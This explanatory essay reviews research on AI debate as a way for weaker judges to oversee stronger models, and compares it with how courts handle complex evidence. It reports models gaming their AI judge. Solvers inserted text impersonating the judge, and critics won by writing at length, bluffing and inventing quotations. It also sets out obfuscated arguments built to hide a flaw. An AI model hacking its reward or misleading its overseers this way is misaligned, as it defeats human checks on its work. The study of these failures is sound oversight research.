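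1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acts as solver. It reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and judges whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts accept the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
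5. Training adjusts the shared model to earn more in both roles. The judge never changes.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the solver. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward came from the known answers, which shows roughly how well the solver could do with a perfect judge.

The researchers tracked the judge's performance using the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, giving a correlation of 0.61. If the solver then learns to write more persuasively, and the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95 while the correlation falls to 0.15.

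Without a critic, the real experiment went much like this invented one. The judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

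With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between a fallible judge and a perfect one.

The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop training. When they showed the judge two solutions side by side with no critique, the solver hacked the judge faster than before. Arnesen and colleagues had found that hearing both sides helped a judge more than refutation did, but a second solution evidently does not protect a judge from a solver that is learning to exploit it.

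Some of the stability may come from slower learning rather than from debate. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, so each training step changed the model less, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A model that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A run without a critic at the same learning rate would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also rests on few runs: four with debate, three without a critic and one with known answers.

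### A critic that wins by talking more

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, it wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect, because a solver that loses whatever it writes gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one.

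Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think that training with debate will end in judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. But a critic who has found a subtle error may need more than 150 words to show it to the judge.

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because the finished system uses only the solver's first answer. The actual critic fell short of this ideal. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution.

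Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to attack. The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were free to report what they believed, but a critic that gets more reward when the solver loses is unlikely to keep doing so.

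The reward also taught solvers to ignore prompts that told them to give wrong answers, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as those without such prompts. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned during training to mislead people might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

They also trained a critic separately, using the known answers. It learned to classify solutions well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The main obstacle was therefore getting the judge to recognise a flaw, not finding one. The judge may have been too inconsistent, or too hard to sway, for the critic to learn how to convince it.

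Another set of runs used a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic now bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Software that verifies quotations would catch this, but the protocol had none. Letting the solver reply to the critique kept the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, though a reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge. Rebuttals may therefore be useful mainly when the critic is dishonest and the judge is easily misled, which would explain why they did not help in tests with honest critics.

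Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths at about the same time, with less encouraging results. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse as training continued. A solver can improve even when the judge makes many mistakes. If the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

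Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, on which their starting model already solved most problems and the judge already recognised most correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, a critic can win only five times by pointing out a wrong answer, and must mislead the judge to win the rest. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak.

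This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty of the problems. The two experiments also used different models, and Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's words after seeing it exploit the judge. Their results with and without that limit suggest that the rules of the debate mattered at least as much as the problems.

### What separates the successes from the failures

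Debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could give the judge something the judge lacked. When a story was hidden from the judge, the debaters supplied evidence from it. When the task was a program or a puzzle, the critic pointed out mistakes the judge would have missed, and debate failed when the critic was no better than the judge at finding them. In training, debate also needed rules to keep the critic from being able to win no matter what the solver wrote.

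The experiments give less support to the idea that truth emerges from a long exchange of arguments. Judges usually needed only a case for each answer or one good critique, and the clearest exception involved a deliberately weakened judge. Nearly all the tasks also had a definite answer that the researchers could look up. Debate may work less well on research plans or policy advice, where no such answer exists and a critic who is persuasive but wrong is harder to catch.

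| Experiment | Task | Judge | What the judge lacks | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | Story questions | People | Little: the story is visible | No debate | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Story questions | People | The story | Consultancy | 84% against 74% with human debaters; 78% against 80% with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Story questions | People and AI models | The story | Consultancy | Debate better, and more so with more skilled debaters |
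| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) | Stories, maths, code, logic | AI models | The story; on other tasks, only ability | Consultancy | Gain on stories, not reproduced elsewhere |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Story questions | GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts | The story | Three forms of consultancy | 77% against 68 to 75%; training added 4 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 and climate | People with prior beliefs; AI models | An unbiased starting point | Single adviser | People 4 to 10% better with debate |
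| Elasky and colleagues | Code, puzzles, maths | Weaker AI models | Ability | Consultancy | Significantly more accurate in five of eight pairings |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Competition-style maths, with training | Weaker AI model | Ability | Training without a critic | Peak of 74.7% against 72.6%, and no collapse afterwards |
| Wells and colleagues (2026) | Easier maths, with training | Weaker AI model | Ability | Training without a critic | Solver improved, but the critic exploited the judge |

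## Can a false argument be too complex to refute?

The critics in the maths experiments read solutions short enough to check line by line. Developers also want to use debate for questions whose full justification may take thousands of steps. In an argument that long, a dishonest debater can sometimes include an error that neither side can find. The opponent of such an obfuscated argument may know that its conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge a flaw.

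### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano came across this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges (*Debate update*, 2020). The debaters argued about simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Michael and colleagues report that many of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. The judges had to be careful readers who were weak at physics, so each had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

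At first, dishonest debaters could rely on ordinary evasion, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop it. Debaters had to state their claims explicitly, and the debate then focused on one disputed claim at a time. If a debater used a vague word, the opponent could ask that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, what it meant. This made it harder to change the meaning later. Debaters could also dispute whether a set of true claims supported the answer.

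None of these rules stopped a debater from making a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They gave examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every claim.

The method works even when the dishonest debater does not know where the error will end up. Suppose Alice has to defend the false conclusion that a bridge is safe. She picks a related statement that she and Bob both consider about 50% likely, such as "the third cable carries more than half the load". She then claims both that this statement is true and that, if it is true, the bridge is safe. Because the bridge is unsafe, exactly one of the two claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split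 each claim in the same way, using a new statement with even odds each time. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, and 127 of them are true.

Bob may know that the bridge is unsafe because he has studied hundreds of bridges and this one resembles those that failed. But he can't infer anything about the third cable from that. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often right to be 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, justify it in steps a layperson can check. An AI system that has learned from a huge number of examples may be in the same position.

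The evidence from these debates is suggestive but limited. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so nobody knows how often an equally skilled opponent would have failed to find them. However, Barnes and Christiano thought AI models might be better than people at making such arguments.

### One bad step in a hundred

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error, and she must check 50 steps to have an even chance. If she starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, and the one step she checks is correct, her confidence should rise to only about 50.3%.

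Now suppose the bridge is safe, Alice is honest, and all 100 steps hold. Bob is the dishonest debater this time, and he can say exactly what he said before.

| | The bridge is unsafe | The bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says | Every step holds | Every step holds |
| Bob says | One step is wrong, but I can't tell which | One step is wrong, but I can't tell which |
| A randomly chosen step holds | 99% of the time | 100% of the time |
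| Who should win | Bob | Alice |

A judge who always believes Alice in such debates accepts every obfuscated falsehood, while one who always believes Bob rejects every true conclusion that depends on such an argument. If half of 1,000 debates are about safe bridges, each judge makes 500 mistakes. A judge who checks one random step per debate and rejects the argument only when that step fails catches about five of the 500 falsehoods. In training, always believing Alice would reward obfuscation, and always believing Bob would teach debaters to avoid true answers that need long arguments and to claim that an opponent's argument has an error somewhere.

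Honest arguments in the physics debates depended on many claims being correct. When Barnes and Christiano wrote some out for comparison, each had around 30 claims before it was half finished, and an error in any of a large number of claims could undermine the whole argument. The honest debater often needed the judge to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them hold.

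Bob could start a debate about why Alice's argument is so convoluted, which Barnes and Christiano agreed was the obvious next thing to try. But Bob's only explanation may be that, in his experience, problems approached this way become messy, and he cannot prove that to a layperson. Honest debaters also sometimes give convoluted arguments, because they have to spell out intuitions the judge does not share.

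### Why halving does not find the error

In the ledger example, Bob reached the false entry in ten halvings because he could add up each half and see which total was wrong. In the bridge argument, he cannot tell which half contains the error. If he guesses each time, seven halvings will narrow the debate to a single step, which has about a 1% chance of containing the error, the same as if the judge had picked a step at random.

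Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test can show that such a number is the product of smaller ones without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is wrong. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor. RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently.

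Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would defeat debate. Bob may convince the judge that the proof behind his test is much easier to check than a search for factors. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof as evidence that it has none, without giving her argument the same benefit. Barnes and Christiano thought arguments about physics were harder to tell apart in this way.

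Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains how much work this can add. Suppose Alice, an AI debater, solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If she instead writes only her own 1,000 steps, and then explains the one that her opponent, Bob, disputes, she writes 2,000. But this works only if Bob knows which step to dispute.

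The same post considers letting Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. In the example about factors, he would multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If she said it had none, he could produce the factor. For this to work, Bob must invent questions that he can answer but that Alice cannot distinguish from the real ones. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, he cannot feasibly invent a question together with its answer. A commenter also pointed out that the fresh copy could reply "I don't know", and the post offers no way to make the protocol work in general.

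### Letting the opponent be unsure

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer asks Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". The software draws an answer at random with that probability. Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
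2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The software draws answers to the subclaims using Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. On average, Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
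5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 to examine it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides the small claim that remains. Alice gains or loses the difference between that judgement and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate more than recovers her earlier losses.

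To see how this stops obfuscation, suppose Alice splits the false claim about the bridge directly into its 100 steps. (A real debate would take several rounds to get there.) Bob replies that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true, but still says the whole argument is false. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Since she doesn't know where the error is, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, which averages to zero. She can therefore expect to earn only the reward in step 1, which she gets by giving an answer that Bob also considers likely.

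The theorem behind the protocol states that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with computing power not too far above hers can hold her average gains down to roughly what she earns by answering correctly. But the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 8 to the power of *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. Ten subclaims would make that factor about a billion, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits a claim into a few parts at a time. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which a developer would not have. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

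Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, to give him time to adapt.

### Which true arguments survive?

The protocol must also let an honest Alice win. Suppose the bridge is safe and all 100 steps hold, but Bob lies and gives the same probabilities as before. Whichever step Alice challenges, the judge confirms it and she gains 0.01. That is only 0.01 more than she would average with a false argument, so the verdict is about as uninformative as a check of one random step.

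Alice does much better if no single item of evidence is decisive. Suppose she claims that most of 90 studies find a drug effective, and 60 of them do. To argue that she is wrong, Bob must cast doubt on at least 15 of those 60 studies. However he spreads his doubts, he must give some sound study at least a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can challenge that study and gain at least 0.25.

The paper calls this property stability. A way of splitting a claim is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the individual subclaims can cause only a small error in the conclusion. Formally, let *z* be the list of true answers to the subclaims, and let *M* be the rule that turns such a list into an answer to the main question. Consider any way of drawing a random list *z*′ in which each answer, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* > 0 and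 every such way of drawing *z*′,

P[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ *ρε*.

A small *ρ* means an argument is robust. In the drug example, *ρ* is 4 because a 25% chance of error in each supporting study is enough to overturn the majority every time. In the bridge argument, *ρ* is 100 because making one random step false always overturns the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong. A claim with four parts that must all hold also has a *ρ* of 4, so an argument can be robust even when every part must hold, if it has few parts.

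The condition excludes true arguments that depend on a long list of necessary steps, as many mathematical proofs do, or on a majority of one or two. Alice needs only one stable way to split her claim into subclaims, but sometimes she may know only unstable ones, even if she can answer every subclaim correctly. She will then lose even though her answer is true. The paper describes this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because an honest Bob can still win on average against false arguments, stable or not.

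That limitation is reasonable when each step depends on a rough human judgement, since a conclusion that needs 100 such judgements to be exactly right deserves suspicion anyway. The limitation is more serious in mathematics, and the paper suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and debate only the rest. For software, it suggests that Alice provide enough overlapping tests that her case does not depend on any single one.

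The 2025 version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, defined stability by how the probability of each subclaim changed given the others, which caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision, which adds them as authors, instead uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues improved on prover-estimator debate for the same class of arguments. Their guarantee that honesty is rewarded applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a developer could not be sure about any particular one. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable, because Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's strategy.

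Neither protocol solves the problem for the true 100-step argument. Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the barrier. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or it might use some knowledge of how human judgement works instead of treating it as a black box. They doubt that the second approach could go as far as it does in classical proofs about computation, because that would mean reading the "code" behind a person's judgement.

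### Has it happened in practice?

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories. Of the debates that judges got wrong, they classed only 4%, or about one debate, as hard for an attentive judge to follow. They point out several differences from the physics debates. Their debaters could quote evidence and the judge could ask questions, whereas Barnes and Christiano had deliberately chosen tricky questions to explore the limits of debate.

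The result is weak evidence about harder questions, because the stories gave a dishonest debater little chance to use this strategy. The honest debater could reread the whole story to check a claim, and debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of a story on average to settle a question. A 750-character turn is also too short for a 100-step argument. The errors that Barnes and Christiano describe arise when the full justification is far too long to read and nobody can look up the disputed point.

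The dishonest debaters may also have missed strategies that would have worked. Michael and colleagues note that this is hard to detect from transcripts, since a researcher would have to think of the missed strategy and guess whether it would have fooled the judge. A student who takes part in a few dozen debates has much less opportunity to discover such a strategy than a model rewarded in training for every win.

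The maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues also leave the question open. Their separately trained critic classified solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. It may sometimes have detected that a solution was wrong without being able to identify the wrong line.

Michael and colleagues hope that judges who cannot follow a debate will report that they are unsure. A judge who stays near 50% on an obfuscated argument gives the dishonest debater almost no reward. But only 88% of the verdicts their judges gave with at least 95% confidence were right. A judge who checks five of an argument's hundred steps, finds all five correct and becomes 95% confident would reward the obfuscation that the protocol is supposed to discourage.

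## How do courts deal with complexity used as a tactic?

According to an old legal saying, a lawyer should make a good case clear to the judge and try to confuse him about a bad one. Garner, in *Weighing the arguments for and against obfuscation in court*, thinks lawyers should not try to confuse the judge, because judges want clear points. He concedes that explaining a weak case very clearly may only make its weakness obvious. Franklin Strier, one of the critics whose claims Vidmar examines in *The Performance of the American Civil Jury* (1998), thought lawyers do gain from confusing jurors, because jurors are easier to mislead than judges.

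A lawyer can confuse a fact-finder without using an obfuscated argument, which is one whose flaw neither side can find. Suppose the buyer asks for the supplier's records, and the supplier sends 200,000 pages. One of them contains the clerk's register, which shows that the signed contract arrived on 27 February. The supplier's case has a costly flaw, one that the opponent knows about or could find, but only by spending a lot of time or money.

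Now suppose the supplier's expert testifies that the ink is too fresh for a February signature, but has misused a statistical test. The buyer's expert sees this technical flaw at once and can point to the line where it occurs, but the jurors cannot follow her explanation.

Finally, suppose the supplier's accounting software reports that the buyer still owes £12,000 for earlier deliveries. The buyer is sure it has paid, but neither side's accountants can find the mistake among millions of calculations. Only this unlocated flaw matches the problem that Barnes and Christiano described. A costly flaw is expensive to find and show, and a technical flaw is one the judge can't recognise, but the opponent can't show an unlocated flaw at all because they can't find it.

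Lawyers call all three kinds of case complex, along with many others. Stempel notes in *A More Complete Look at Complexity* that the American Law Institute once defined complex litigation simply as litigation with many parties in many places. He compares following such a case to keeping track of the romances in a soap opera.

### Burying the opponent

If a reviewer reads 100 pages an hour and costs £50 an hour, the buyer must pay £100,000 to have the supplier's 200,000 pages read. A buyer with £40,000 at stake would give up rather than pay that. Filing many motions, which are formal requests to the judge, works the same way, because the buyer must pay a lawyer to answer each one, however weak.

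A lawyer can sometimes defeat a mass of documents without having to read them all. Garner describes a Texas appeal in which an insurer, Centaur, tried to reopen a judgment against it and sent the court a crate of documents. The opposing lawyer, Marvin Sloman, won with a short letter that did not dispute their contents. He wrote that Centaur needed affidavits or other proper evidence of its defence, and that nobody had authenticated the documents. Under the court's rules, that work was Centaur's responsibility.

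Document dumps are weak evidence about whether AI debaters will find flaws. A model can read 200,000 pages far more cheaply than a team of lawyers can, and in self-play neither side has more money than the other. Document dumps are better evidence about whether a debater can show a flaw to the judge, because the judge's time is still limited. An AI debater could also make more claims than its opponent has room to answer.

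### Jargon and credentials

Courts allow experts to testify because jurors lack the knowledge to decide technical questions alone, yet courts ask the same jurors to choose between the experts. Hans and Saks (2018) call this a central paradox but still see much to recommend in trials before ordinary judges and juries.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested what jurors do when they can't follow an expert. They showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his cancer. The worker's expert gave the same evidence in either plain language ("liver disease") or technical language ("hepatomegaly"), and had either impressive or modest credentials. The table shows how many jurors found for the worker.

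| Expert's credentials | Technical language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive | 91% | 64% |
| Modest | 64% | 83% |

When the language was technical, jurors relied on the expert's credentials. Each group had only 12 to 16 people, so these percentages depend on a few jurors. But the jurors' estimates of the chance that PCBs had caused the illness differed even more. After technical testimony, the estimates averaged 96% if the expert had impressive credentials and 49% if he did not.

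An expert with impressive credentials was also significantly more persuasive in technical language than in plain language, which would help a lawyer hoping to confuse the jury. *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence* (Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues, 2001) found something similar with 120 mock jurors. Technical language made the evidence harder for jurors to process, but it made the witnesses more credible when the evidence was clear.

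The video had no cross-examination, and the defence expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an opponent who explained things clearly would have removed the effect. The jurors also did not discuss the case before deciding.

Complicated questions may be less useful to a lawyer than complicated testimony. Evans, Lee and Lyon (2009), in *Complex Questions Asked by Defense Lawyers But Not Prosecutors Predicts Convictions*, measured the complexity of lawyers' questions in transcripts of 46 child sexual abuse trials. More complex questions from the defence were associated with convictions rather than acquittals, contrary to their prediction. Perhaps jurors disliked seeing a lawyer confuse a child, or perhaps defence lawyers asked such questions more often when their case was weak.

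Of all legal experience, courts' experience with technical flaws applies most directly to debate, at least when the judge is a person. A human judge might trust the debater that sounds more like an expert, and AI debaters can use jargon even though they have no university posts to compare.

### How well do juries cope?

If complex evidence confused juries more than judges, juries and judges should disagree more often in complex trials. *Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) tested this prediction in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 American judges. The judges' ratings separated the difficulty of the evidence, the difficulty of the law and the amount of information. None of the three was significantly related to whether judge and jury agreed.

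The result is evidence against the idea that juries are uniquely unfit for complex cases. It is weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct, since judge and jury may make the same mistake, as in Kalven and Zeisel's study. The judges in Vidmar's review were confident about juries. In one survey, 94% of federal judges in Georgia said juries understood the evidence in negligence cases.

Laboratory studies, which can vary complexity while holding the facts constant, are less reassuring. In a 1996 experiment by Horowitz and colleagues, adults eligible for jury service watched a trial with several plaintiffs whose injuries differed. The jurors awarded sums that matched the injuries only when there was little information and the witnesses spoke fairly plainly. Complex language did not affect what jurors remembered, so they apparently knew what the witnesses had said but couldn't use it. Having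 more plaintiffs also made jurors blame the defendant less, despite evidence to the contrary.

Simple aids reduce some of these errors:

- **Notes.** ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1994), in *Effects of Notetaking on Verdicts and Evidence Processing in a Civil Trial*, played a two-hour recording of a trial over toxic chemicals to 192 mock jurors. Those who could take notes performed better. Horowitz and Forsterlee (2001), in *The effects of note-taking and trial transcript access on mock jury decisions*, tested whole juries, and found that those with notes could tell the plaintiffs' claims apart.
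- **Early instructions.** In ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois's *Juror Competence in Civil Trials* (1993), 48 adults heard the judge explain the law either before or after the evidence. Those who heard it first distinguished clearly among four plaintiffs with claims of different strength.
- **Questions.** Heuer and Penrod let jurors in randomly chosen trials put written questions to witnesses. This helped jurors most when the evidence or the law was difficult, though the finding rests on questionnaires and not on a check of the verdicts.

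A debate judge usually has these aids already. The judge reads a transcript, knows the question from the start and can sometimes question the debaters.

Juries also have an advantage over a lone debate judge. A 1981 report for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, concluded that large and varied groups seem to do better than individuals at complex fact-finding. They are more likely to include someone able, they remember more and they catch one another's mistakes. Field research supports this. In the late 1980s a committee of the American Bar Association made detailed case studies of jury comprehension in complex trials. Cecil, Hans and Wiggins (1991), in *Citizen Comprehension of Difficult Issues*, report from case studies that individual jurors varied in competence but that the more knowledgeable ones guided the others. Asking the same AI judge for eight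 verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did, averages out some random errors but does not add anyone with different knowledge, such as a juror who knows accounting.

### Are some cases too complex for a jury?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In the 1970s, some federal judges began to deny juries in very large lawsuits. They relied partly on a footnote in a 1970 Supreme Court decision, which listed "the practical abilities and limitations of juries" among the factors that determine whether the right applies.

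Two appeals courts then disagreed about whether a case could be too complex for a jury. *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979) arose from the collapse of a property company. The trial judge had refused a jury because he expected the trial to last up to two years. The Ninth Circuit reversed him and rejected any complexity exception to the right to a jury. The majority thought good lawyers could explain even a very complicated case to jurors.

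In *In re Japanese Electronic Products* (1980), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring to drive them out of business with low prices. The parties had produced more than 20 million documents for inspection and over 100,000 pages of depositions (testimony taken before trial). The Third Circuit appeals court held that a party's right to a fair process can outweigh the right to a jury when a jury could not decide the case rationally. The Japanese companies eventually won without a trial, on the ground that the evidence against them was too weak to justify one.

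The Supreme Court did not settle the disagreement. A 1981 article, *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, had advised the Court to keep the right to a jury if it had to choose, because abolishing jury trials in complex cases would stop researchers from studying how juries handle them and finding evidence that might show the Court was wrong. Lempert (1993), in a later work with the same title, reported that most federal courts still felt bound to provide a jury whenever one party insisted.

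Both lawsuits mainly involved costly and technical flaws. The lawyers knew what they disagreed about and worried that jurors would not absorb it. Replacing the jury with a judge might help with that, but not if the judge's own experts could not find the error either.

English lawyers have had the same argument about fraud trials. In the Jubilee Line case, prosecutors accused several men of corruption over contracts to extend a London underground line. The trial began in June 2003 and collapsed in March 2005 without a verdict, after repeated interruptions for illness and legal argument. Critics of juries cited it as proof that ordinary people could not follow such cases. But the psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock interviewed the jurors afterwards and found that they had kept a good grasp of the evidence. The trial failed because of its length and management, so we can learn almost nothing from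 it about false arguments in a debate. *Juror comprehension and complexity* (2001), which examines studies of three very different jury systems, also disputes the assumption that complexity generally defeats jurors.

### When the defendant cannot find the error

The Post Office scandal in Britain is closer to a case in which people know a flaw exists but cannot locate it. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, reported that money was missing. Many of them knew they had taken nothing but could not say which entry was wrong or why. In 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls.

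These defendants were in much the same position as Bob in the bridge example, except that engineers at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, knew of some of the errors and kept records of them. With full disclosure, the defendants' experts could have begun to find the errors, so in many cases the flaw was hidden or hard to find, rather than unknown to everyone. In an obfuscated argument, there are no such records to disclose.

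Legal history may contain purer examples that nobody will ever recognise. If neither side can find an error, at trial or later, the verdict stands and no scholar writes about it, so the lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

### Court remedies and their debate counterparts

Courts have several procedures for limiting complexity. Most have a rough equivalent in debate, and each could also hurt an honest debater.

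| Court remedy | Nearest debate rule | Possible cost to an honest debater | Effect on an unlocated flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and pages | Word limits | Too little room to explain a subtle point | Keeps out some long arguments, including true ones |
| Splitting the issues | Debating one disputed claim at a time | Losing evidence that bears on several claims together | None, because nobody knows which claim to choose |
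| Proportional discovery | A cap on questions to the opponent | Never asking the question that would expose the lie | None |
| Summaries of large records | Subtotals, as in the ledger | Extra work, and a risk of small slips | None, unless the opponent can tell which summary is wrong |
| Special masters | Sending part of the debate to a better-equipped judge | Delay, and that judge's own mistakes | Some, if the master can check many more steps |
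| Court-appointed experts | A neutral model that advises the judge | Losing whenever the adviser is wrong | Some, if the adviser can see what the debaters cannot |
| Joint questioning of experts | Debaters questioning each other directly | Looking worse than a more fluent opponent | Does not find the flaw, but may reveal that neither side can |

Time limits have the most data. Susman and Jolly (2017), in *An Empirical Study on Jury Trial Innovations*, favour giving each party a fixed number of hours. They argue that this also reduces discovery, because a lawyer who expects only a few days in court will find it hard to justify collecting testimony that no juror will hear. In a survey of 936 lawyers, 47% of those who had tried time limits recommended them and 31% did not. A Seventh Circuit project tested limits in only seven trials, and most responses indicated no effect on fairness or efficiency.

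Susman and Jolly also cite research on patent trials by Mark Lemley and colleagues, which found that the length of a trial generally did not favour either party. They infer that reasonable time limits are safe even in very technical cases. This goes too far, because a limit that caused as many wrong verdicts for patent owners as against them would leave the parties' success rates unchanged.

A limit also affects trials and AI debates differently when claims are quicker to make than to refute. Suppose each side has ten hours, and the supplier makes claims that take five minutes to state and twenty minutes to refute. The supplier can make 120 claims, and the buyer would need 40 hours to answer them all. Under Irving and colleagues' rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate, the buyer could refute the worst claim and stop. Jurors don't follow that rule and may believe any claim the buyer leaves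 unanswered. AI training can still need a limit, as Kenton and colleagues found when their critic won by length alone.

Splitting a case lets the fact-finder concentrate on one issue. In 1985 a federal court in Ohio combined hundreds of claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, and asked the jury to decide only whether the drug could have done so. The jury found that it had not, and the trial ended without evidence about negligence or damages. In a simulated trial over toxic chemicals, juries found for the plaintiffs less often when the issues were separated, but the average award was higher. These results don't show whether splitting a case makes verdicts more accurate.

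A milder version is the special verdict form, on which jurors answer specific questions instead of only naming the winner. Heuer and Penrod found that it helped jurors more than having the judge summarise or comment on the evidence. A debate judge could likewise rule on each disputed claim before choosing a winner. This would help with flaws that take much work or technical knowledge to find, but a judge with 100 questions to answer still would not know which answer is wrong.

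US federal courts limit discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case, considering factors such as the money at stake and each party's access to the information. Parties must also hand over documents either as they normally keep them or sorted to match the requests, which makes it harder to hide the clerk's register among 200,000 pages. But a judge applying the proportionality limit may refuse the request that would have uncovered the register. Block and colleagues' experiment with hidden facts suggests that such a refusal could be a serious loss, because adversarial hearings did well only when the deserving party had a clue to what the other side knew.

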